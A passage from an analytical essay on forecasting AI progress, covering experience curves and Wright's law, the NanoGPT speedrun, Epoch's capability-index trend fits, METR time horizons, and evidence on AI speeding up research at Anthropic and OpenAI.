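The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from small errors in the estimated trend, and it grows faster. It overtakes the first when τ exceeds m, meaning the forecast period is longer than the historical record.

They tested this with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good years tended to come in runs, as did bad ones. They found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though there were fewer cases.

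These results give some reason to expect an established trend to continue. Several technologies in the data clearly changed trend, but not often or severely enough to make the forecasts useless. However, RL for reasoning has only about two years of public results. With that little data, Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that the main risk in a forecast more than two years ahead is a wrong estimate of the slope.

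### Why some technologies learn slowly

Wright's law describes the pattern but doesn't explain why one product has a learning rate of 44% and another 5%. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives an explanation from a simple model of trial and error.

Suppose first that a technology has one part, with a cost c between 0 and 1. An engineer tries a new version whose cost is a random number in that range and keeps it if it is cheaper. The chance of success is c, and a success halves the cost on average, so the expected fall per attempt is c × c/2. As the part gets cheaper, improvements become rarer and smaller. After a large number of attempts t, the cost is roughly proportional to 1/t, so doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the cost.

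In most technologies, a change to one part affects others. A more powerful engine may need a stronger mount and a larger fuel pump, and the engineer has to accept or reject all three changes together. If d parts must change at once, the engineer accepts the changes only if the new versions cost less in total, which becomes much less likely as d rises.

| Parts that change together (d) | Chance of success when each part costs 0.1 | b | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
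|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 1/2 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 1/3 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.11% | 1/4 | 16% |

The general result is b = 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. The table assumes γ = 1, so three interacting parts give roughly the typical 20%. The total number of parts has no effect on the long-run rate, so a machine with thirty parts improves as fast as one with ten if each change affects the same small number of parts in both.

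When some parts are more entangled than others, the part that is hardest to improve eventually limits how fast the whole technology improves. If that part comes to make up most of the total cost, the technology goes through long periods without progress, broken by occasional large gains. If many parts are equally hard to improve, their gains average out and progress looks steady. A year without progress may therefore mean only that a rare improvement to the bottleneck hasn't happened yet, as may have been the case with Atari agents in 2016.

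The model leaves out a lot. In it, engineers try changes at random and learn nothing from past attempts, and the connections between parts never change. McNerney and colleagues suggest testing the model by comparing the learning rates of real products with engineers' maps of how their parts interact, but they did not do so, and γ is hard to measure independently.

The base model, tasks, graders and training software all interact, which could slow RL according to the experience-curve model. When Microsoft's engineers changed the base model during a run, they first had to train the new one on about a million of the old one's solutions. The experience-curve model predicts that each attempt at improvement will be more likely to succeed if developers can make such parts easier to replace separately.

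### Solar modules, nuclear plants and coal

Solar and nuclear power both entered practical use in the 1950s, but solar then became cheaper while nuclear became more expensive. Farmer and Lafond report that solar cells cost $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 prices. By 2013, solar modules cost $0.82 per watt, about 1/2,330 of that price.

The decline was faster at first. In the 24 years before 1980, prices fell by roughly a sixth each year, or about eightyfold in total. Since 1980 the decline has averaged about 10% a year, which amounts to a roughly thirtyfold fall by 2013. So even this famously steady technology improved fastest early on when measured in calendar time, but the slower decline that followed lasted for more than three decades. Prices also rose for a while in the 2000s, partly because materials became more expensive, and a forecaster who took that as the end of the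 trend would have been wrong.

Electricity from nuclear plants in the United States generally became two to three times as expensive over the period, even as operators gained experience. For several decades, expert forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three. Part of the explanation is that plants were made safer, which costs money. Measured by price per unit of electricity, that added cost looks like a failure to improve.

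Coal-fired electricity shows how one input that doesn't get cheaper can limit how far the total cost falls. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend. The cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for much of the twentieth century but began rising around 1980. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of the electricity, so even if everything else became free, the total could fall only 2.5-fold. In agentic RL, the time that experts spend writing tasks and checking graders could have a similar effect. If compute became cheaper and expert time did not, expert time would make up a growing share of the cost, and further savings on compute would matter less.

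### Which technologies get a curve, and where it starts

Nuclear power is missing from Farmer and Lafond's test. They removed 13 of their 66 initial technologies because their costs had not fallen significantly, including crude oil, petrol and maize. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement over each technology's whole record, and a forecaster partway through that record would not have known which technologies would qualify. Their result applies to technologies that turned out to improve, so someone who is unsure whether a trend will last needs a wider forecast range than they give.

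The full set of 66 was already a favourable selection. Lafond and colleagues note that the database behind all three forecasting studies was built from published experience curves and is not a representative sample of products. Most failures are missing, as they are from the histories of machine-learning methods.

Published records also tend to begin after production does. Suppose a factory's records start in a year when it made 1,000 units, and its output grows by 5% a year. If it had always grown at that rate, it would have made about 20,000 units before the records began. Someone who counts from zero will see experience double in the second year, when it really grew by about 5%. They will attribute that year's small fall in cost to a doubling of experience, so their estimate of the learning rate will be far too low. Lafond and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the missing output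 from the growth rate, which is one reason milk's learning rate is so high.

The starting date of an experience curve for RL is a matter of choice. Researchers had used RL on games, and developers had used it on chat models, for years before o1. A curve that starts in 2024 leaves out that experience, so cumulative experience would double many times in quick succession at first because the count starts near zero.

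### One design or a whole industry

Wright studied the manufacture of a fixed design. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) stresses that his results did not cover improvement from new designs. A single design can improve for a long time. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well. But Jovanovic (1995) argues that productivity growth on any one process probably has a limit, and long-run growth has to come from inventing new processes.

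Engineers often draw a single design's performance over time as an S-curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens. An industry's performance can still rise in a nearly straight line if each new design takes over before the old one levels off, and so can the performance of a series of RL recipes.

Manufacturing provides evidence that such a succession of designs can continue for decades, as it did for transistors. But the industry's past trend can't be used to predict whether the next design will arrive on time, so a forecaster also needs to look at designs still in the laboratory.

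### The NanoGPT speedrun

Machine learning has few records of the same product being made with fewer resources over time. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants start from a copy of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and use eight Nvidia H100 chips. They must reach a loss of 3.28 on a held-out part of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

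In an April note, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The training time fell 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, halving every four to five months on average. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that the amount of computation fell nearly in step with the time. Contestants therefore reduced the time mostly by training with less computation, and only a little by running the same computation faster.

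An informal analysis checked whether the record follows an experience curve by plotting training time against record number on logarithmic axes. The slope was −0.80 up to about the twelfth record and −0.53 afterwards. In Wright's terms, training time fell by 43% with each doubling of the number of records at first, and by 31% later. The early ideas seem to have been worth more, but the later slope held fairly steady.

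The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Performance improved 31-fold over the 77 records, and a single line from the first record to the last has a slope of −0.79. The two separate slopes, joined at the twelfth record, would give only a 20-fold improvement. The rest must come from a sudden drop in training time near the break or from later records that were faster than the fitted line predicts. A drop is plausible because the twelfth record brought a 30% speed-up by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released software tool.

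The number of records is also a weak measure of experience, because it counts only successes. In McNerney and colleagues' model with one part, each success halves the cost on average, but successes become steadily rarer. The cost therefore falls exponentially with the number of successes but follows a power law in the number of attempts. The speedrun's failed attempts are not recorded, so its slopes can't be compared directly with those of aircraft or solar modules. The speedrun's pace was also very uneven over calendar time.

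METR's note is more informative about where the gains came from. It uses an AI coding tool to sort every record by the origin of its main idea. Ideas imported from published work or existing software sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, imports account for more than half of the total speedup and inventions for about a seventh. Most of the first 20 records, set up to January 2025, used imported or adapted ideas. Only one used an invention, a training algorithm called Muon, compared with a third of later records.

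Much of the contest's early speed came from catching up with what researchers elsewhere already knew. The contest began five years after OpenAI trained the original GPT-2, and its first entrants could draw on all the work done since. METR cites two analyses, both starting in 2019, in which the computation needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Within the contest, training time fell by a factor of about 6.6 a year. Measuring only from the contest's start in May 2024 would therefore greatly overstate the underlying rate of invention.

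Two of the most original ideas, a new form of attention and a new way of encoding pairs of tokens, appeared late in the contest, in records 58 and 62. Shallow and moderate ideas still produced most of the improvement, accounting for about 21-fold of the total. Muon later spread to much larger models, including Kimi K2, but METR warns that other tricks may help only at small scale.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated the ideas in these records shallow to moderate, similar to a random sample of recent human ideas. Nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used or how often they failed. METR later noted that successful AI contributions are more likely to be reported, and that the size of these contributions is hard to compare with human effort.

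### What would count as experience in RL?

The compute used in a single RL run is a poor match for Wright's x, although most published curves plot it on the horizontal axis, because a new run usually starts again from a base model. Developers carry over a better recipe, a larger stock of tasks and graders, and what their staff have learned. A count of serious experiments, including failures, would be closest to the attempts in McNerney and colleagues' model. Total RL compute across all runs is a cruder substitute. Leading developers publish neither figure.

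Cost is easier to define. It could be the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a fixed set of agent tasks. Similar measures fell for years in image recognition and language modelling. Cost could also be the price of completing a given task with a given reliability, which includes the cost of long answers.

If experience is measured by total RL compute, a learning rate of 20% means that cost falls by 20% each time that total doubles. Tenfold growth every four months, the pace between o1 and o3, gives about ten doublings a year and would cut cost by 89% a year. Fourfold growth a year gives two doublings and would cut it by 36%. If growth slowed from the first pace to the second, a chart of cost against time would show a severe slowdown even though the learning rate had not changed.

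The analogy fails in some important ways. An experience curve tracks the cost of something producers can already make, while much of the interest in RL is in tasks that no earlier model could do at any price. Success rates also can't exceed 100%, whereas a cost can keep halving. Experience also moves easily between AI companies when one trains on solutions from another's models, as Nvidia and Microsoft did, so a company's own total can badly understate the experience it benefits from.

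The most important difference from bomber production may be that a finished model can design and run experiments for its successor. If agents make attempts much cheaper, experience could grow faster than compute and offset some of the slowdown that Wright's law predicts. The size of that effect depends on how many attempts an agent needs for each improvement. As of METR's April note, no public evidence showed that anyone had run agents on a contest like the speedrun with a budget large enough to find out.

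## Has the speed-up that came with reasoning models faded?

If RL followed Wright's law, its gains should have slowed once developers could no longer expand RL compute tenfold every few months. The scores of released models don't isolate RL's effect, but they show whether the faster progress that began in 2024 has lasted.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. OpenAI previewed o1 between the two dates. The ECI date is probably a little early, because the usual way to date a change in growth rate is to fit two straight lines that meet. Such lines can't show a sudden jump, so when scores jump and then climb faster, the lines meet some time before the jump.

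### Eight ways to draw the trend

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is time in years and the other letters are constants.

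| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant for each type, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or lines joined at a break | Constant on each side of the break |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
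| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

A flexible curve can follow past scores closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch compared the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added one model at a time, refitting and predicting again, until it ran out of data. The main test was the average error over the next six months. Epoch also reran the comparison with individual models left out, to check whether the result depended on one unusual model.

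The reasoning split did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. In that fit, reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves also forecast individual measures well, so Epoch could not tell whether progress had settled at a new constant rate or was still speeding up. The split also had an advantage that the forecasting test can't remove, because Epoch already knew that reasoning models had turned out to matter when it chose the curves.

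WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted them best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on such restricted conditions. Zhu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, because their RL-trained agents lost much of their advantage when they had few turns. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real acceleration.

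Epoch's study is better at detecting acceleration than at detecting a fade. Five of the eight curves can only hold steady or speed up, and the data stop in April 2026.

### The record up to November 2026

*The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had a record ECI score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2, and Hong names those two as the top models on the index.

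The record was 142 in December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1, and 154 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. It rose by about 13 points a year in the first period and about 21 in the second. If o1 had brought a one-off jump and the record had then gone back to rising 8 points a year, it would have been about 157 in November 2026.

It is clearer that progress has not slowed than that it sped up in 2026. Gemini 3 Pro's true score could be as high as 158, which would make the two rates about 17 and 16. Epoch's refits also change the top scores. Lee reported GPT-6 Astra at 166, and a later fit raised it to 169. If that refit also added three points to Fable 5.2, the rate for the last year would be about 17 on the earlier scale.

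METR's time horizon has also kept growing faster. The first three rows of the table come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), and the last comes from Faisal's summary of press coverage of METR's November update.

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 185 days | 2.0 |
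| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 2.7 |
| As of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.3 |

In 2025 the gains disappointed some forecasters. Greenblatt had thought a large increase in RL might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but without a very large jump.

Forecasts for 2026 were too low. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied less than 20 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person roughly 40 hours.

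### Can METR's tasks still measure the best models?

By March 2026 the best models could complete almost all of METR's older tasks, and Cotra found it very hard to tell strong models apart with them. The longer tasks added in November have made this somewhat easier, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without assuming that METR knows exactly how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the task times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

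The doubling time is more reliable because a constant error cancels out. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler suspects there is one because METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks. They would finish faster than typical experts and make the longest tasks look too short, so the horizon would be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

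METR's suite can therefore still show that the trend continues, but "a working week" could mean two days or more than two weeks.

### How much comes from later training?

Steady overall progress could hide a decline in the gains from RL if pretraining improved at the same time. To separate the two, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, fitted a simple formula to 19 open reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters:

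ECI = a + b × (pretraining loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

Ivanov estimates that c, the yearly gain in ECI when pretraining loss stays the same, is 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best score among open models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at a fixed loss was 52% as large, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

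The 52% covers everything that raises a model's score without lowering its base model's loss, including RL, imitation of stronger models, longer answers and better tools. Developers of open models can copy solutions from closed models, so part of their gain may come from RL that another company did. The formula also adds the effects of pretraining and later training together, although Shen and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds more when the base model is better. If that holds here, some of the progress depends on both stages and can't be divided exactly between them.

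Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to closed models, but OpenAI's models provide a rough check. Their pretraining loss barely changed between o1 and GPT-5.2, while their ECI score rose from 142 to 152 in a year. Training after pretraining therefore added about 10 points a year for OpenAI in 2025, somewhat more than Ivanov found for open models.

The score had risen by 14 points in the seven months before that, between GPT-4o and o1. Progress from reasoning training therefore slowed to less than half its initial rate, but was still faster than the 8 points a year that the whole frontier gained before 2024. Much of the faster progress in 2026 may have other causes, including the fall in pretraining loss that year.

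### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI's help with research may be another cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of that help. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

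Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, says AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link AECI to Epoch's public data, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top end of Epoch's index depends more on maths.

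The estimated speed-up depends on which models and methods the analysis uses:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's fit with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the latest internal models undercut the argument that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to the old rate. That argument can still be made from public models alone. Including the internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

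dprkay still finds it hard to believe there was no jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, which came from the smaller class of model. dprkay also expects a delay of some months before a better model has a visible effect on research, and suspects that Anthropic's speed-up was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is harder to examine, and METR itself calls it substantially uncertain. Lorica adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

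Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even people who saw this evidence disagreed about it. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to combine it. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted the explanation. Of the eleven researchers quoted, two mentioned hiring as a main cause.

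Anthropic's own statements have moved closer to METR's estimate. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

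A factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra judges from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

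### What a doubling would require

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's two main figures imply AI alone has sped up progress about 1.7 times. If overall progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

The effect on researchers would have to be much larger. Cotra treats progress as the sum of growth in training compute, c, and growth in algorithmic efficiency, a, both on a logarithmic scale. AI help speeds up only the second. To double the total while c stays the same, algorithmic growth must rise from a to 2a + c, which is an increase by a factor of

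2 + c/a

This is 3 if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If research labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so speeding it up two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Cotra's final guess is that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

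The agreement is weak support because nobody has measured the exponent in the labour formula for a frontier AI company, and researchers can easily misjudge how much an assistant speeds them up. To work ten times as fast, people must spend 90% less time on each piece of work, including reading results and deciding what to try next. If AI made half of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, they would work only twice as fast.

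### Did each company speed up only once?

A rival explanation appeared soon after METR's report, in a comment on the two-year-old LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024). nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration of the frontier was specific to OpenAI, which led the field for a while as a result. Anthropic's rate of progress did not jump in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, an increase visible in the public ECI even with internal models excluded.

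On this account, each company sped up once, rather than the whole frontier doubling its speed twice. Anthropic may simply have sped up later because it began large-scale RL later than OpenAI. Nobody credited AI assistance for the first speed-up, since the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much. nostalgebraist therefore asks why a similar change a year later needs a different explanation.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough test. The table shows each company's average gain in ECI points per year, calculated from the scores of the first and last model in each period. The models that mark the start and end of OpenAI's periods are, in order, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's are Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.2.

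| Company | Before reasoning models | Up to the first full reasoning model | Rest of 2025 | Up to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 23 | 10 | about 24 |
| Anthropic | 11 | 17 | 11 | about 25 |

The figures support part of the argument. Anthropic's models improved about as much per year in 2025 as they had before reasoning models, and more than twice as fast afterwards. A straight line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 would put Opus 4.5 at 156, above the top of its uncertainty interval (153), so the later speed-up is hard to dismiss as noise.

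But OpenAI also seems to have sped up in 2026, which a single speed-up in 2024 wouldn't explain. The evidence for this second speed-up is thinner. A straight line from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra misses GPT-5.2 by only five points, just outside its interval. The scores for 2026 also come from a later fit, and the first column is very uncertain because the early models' intervals are wide. If the second speed-up is real, OpenAI's recovery in pretraining could have caused it without much help from AI.

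The timing of Anthropic's RL is also a difficulty for nostalgebraist's account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, came out in February 2025, but the company's rate did not rise for good until late that year. The account holds only if Anthropic used RL on a small scale at first and expanded it greatly months later. That is plausible, but the company has published no history of its RL compute.

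The public version of METR's finding on training compute does not settle the matter either. If RL started as a small share of the total, Anthropic could have expanded it enormously without any visible acceleration in total compute. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw separate figures for pretraining and RL, so its staff may have been able to rule this out, but readers of the redacted report can't check.

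The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits nostalgebraist's account well. METR suggests that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Another possible reason is that the combined trend already includes OpenAI's speed-up, since METR's baseline period starts in March 2024. That would make the baseline steeper and any later acceleration look smaller.

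METR and nostalgebraist disagree more about why progress was still fast in late 2026 than about late 2025, when METR also thinks other factors mattered. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that RL caused some of the recent speed-up by making progress easier to achieve. Davidson also points out that if AI did not make researchers much more productive, each unit of research effort must have produced more improvement than before.

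### What OpenAI's research data add

If AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, something similar should be happening at OpenAI, whose models are about equally capable. OpenAI published two sets of figures on this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers were writing code faster, running more experiments and giving agents harder work. The company warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much as those measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

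A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), measured how often agents succeed. In October they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

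A success rate near 50% on these tasks means a time horizon of roughly two to four hours. On METR's own tasks, the best models reach about 40 hours, which is 10 to 20 times as long. Much of the progress on tidy tasks has evidently not yet carried over to OpenAI's daily research, though the in-house success rate doubled in seven months.

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's figures should reduce confidence in METR's conclusion. OpenAI researchers' use of AI tokens had grown about tenfold since July, and the lines of code they changed, read naively, would suggest they were eight times as productive. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If agents had made them many times as productive, one might expect them to run many more experiments.

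Limited chips could explain the level line without contradicting METR. A researcher with a fixed share of compute can't run ten times as many experiments, but can choose and analyse them better. Under Cotra's square-root formula, extra labour still produces some progress when experimental compute stays fixed. OpenAI's token data are also still too recent to show how much agents contribute to finished models, because research that became faster in August or September would have had little effect on models released by November.

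Rising costs may limit how much further this kind of help can grow. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's September charts that a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 of AI a day in August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users in November. Even if OpenAI's true cost is a tenth of these list prices, dprkay sees room for only a few more doublings before the spending becomes unsustainable.

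OpenAI's evidence fits moderate help from AI better than a tenfold gain in every researcher's productivity. It doesn't establish what happened at Anthropic, whose staff may use agents differently and which has not published its most informative data.

### What the rival explanations predict

If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should speed up further as the assistants improve, and other companies with similar agents should show the same pattern. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect AI good enough to replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They name METR's assessment as their largest single reason. Extending the recent rate in a straight line gives a date of late 2027.

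Even if METR is right, the gains may not compound. Cotra notes that improvements become harder to find, so researchers must keep getting more productive just to hold the new pace. Davidson thinks the results so far rule out a severe compute bottleneck, but one could still appear later.

If late adoption of RL explains Anthropic's speed-up, the company's progress should follow a new straight line, about twice as steep as the old one, with no further acceleration from the same cause. The slope should fall once RL can no longer take a growing share of training compute. dprkay thinks this share is already very high and may be impossible to double again. A company that has not yet scaled up RL could still get one speed-up of its own.

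These predictions will be hard to tell apart for some months. At a steady 25 points a year, Anthropic's best ECI score would reach about 186 in May 2027 and 199 in November. If AI assistance doubled the rate smoothly over the same year, the scores would be about 189 and 210. The May difference would be within the usual uncertainty in one model's score. A history of Anthropic's RL compute could settle much of the question sooner, because the late-adoption explanation requires that compute to have risen steeply in late 2025.

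## How much of the current rate should a forecaster expect to last?

Without a history of RL compute at the leading developers, outsiders can't measure how much of today's progress has a temporary cause. A forecaster can still split the rate of progress into parts, decide which must shrink, and calculate what would be left.

### Four sources of progress

A simple formula for progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in points a year, is

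rate = k(c + a) + kw(c + s) + n

Here c is the growth in total training compute, a is the growth in efficiency from better algorithms and data, and s is the growth in RL's share of compute. All three are measured in tenfold increases per year, so fourfold growth in a year is 0.6. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds k points, and a tenfold increase in RL compute adds w times as many. RL compute grows by c + s because it rises with both total compute and RL's share of it. The last term, n, is the yearly gain from new methods.

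Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024. RL for reasoning contributed almost nothing then, so k(c + a) was about 8. Total compute was growing fourfold a year, which makes c about 0.6. The compute needed for a given pretraining loss was halving about every eight months, which makes a about 0.45, so k is about 7.6. The 8 points already include gains from methods that arrived before 2024, so n counts only new methods in excess of the pre-2024 pace of arrivals.

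Ord's exchange rate between RL and pretraining implies that w is 1/3, and the steeper RL slope from better algorithms implies 2/3. With these values, the formula predicts that a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 2.5 to 5.1 points. In a table of record scores from Epoch AI, o3, which had ten times the RL compute of o1, scores 4.4 points higher. The agreement is only rough, because other improvements contributed to o3 and both scores have wide uncertainty intervals.

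RL's share of compute must eventually stop growing because it can't exceed 100%. Raising it from 1% to 50% takes 1.7 tenfold increases, which add 4 to 9 points in total, however fast a developer makes them. If RL started at 0.1%, the total is 7 to 14 points. The formula leaves out the loss of about 2 points from moving half of all compute out of pretraining.

After RL's share of total compute stops growing, RL compute still grows at the same rate as the total. While that rate is fourfold a year, RL adds 1.5 to 3 points a year.

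Total compute can keep growing as long as developers can pay for it. Suppose a developer's training run costs $1 billion, the compute used per run grows fourfold a year, and the price of each operation falls 30% a year. A run would then cost $2.8 billion after one year and about $170 billion after five.

Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support such increases. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 the analysis covers. Todd explains that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic's share grows. If one company earns $90 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns $10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the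 second and 6.6-fold in the third. The combined rate rises although each company's own rate stays constant, and it can never exceed tenfold.

Better algorithms and data have no fixed limit, but some algorithms save more compute in larger runs, so slower growth in compute would also reduce *a*. New methods are the hardest term to forecast because they can add many points one year and none the next.

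### The forecast of a return to the old trend

In early 2026 a forecaster on LessWrong applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizon, which had been doubling every 3.5 months, down from every 7 months. The forecaster attributed much of the speedup to RL budgets growing rapidly from a small base, and thought this growth probably could not continue for much more than another year. The forecaster therefore expected progress to begin slowing in 2026 and return fully to 7-month doublings in 2027.

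In two years, the horizon doubles 24/3.5 = 6.9 times at the faster rate, compared with 24/7 = 3.4 times at the slower one. The extra 3.4 doublings make it about 11 times as long as it would otherwise have been. Even if the rate then falls back completely, the lead remains equal to 3.4 × 7 = 24 months of progress at the old rate, so the temporary speed-up still brings every later milestone forward by two years.

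The size of the lead depends on which measured trend counts as the fast one. METR (2026) revised its time horizons in January with a larger set of tasks and reported several doubling times. The table shows the growth each would produce over two years, compared with growth at a long-run doubling time of 196 days.

| Fast trend | Doubling time | Lead after two years | Equivalent time at the old rate |
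|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 3.6 times | 1.0 years |
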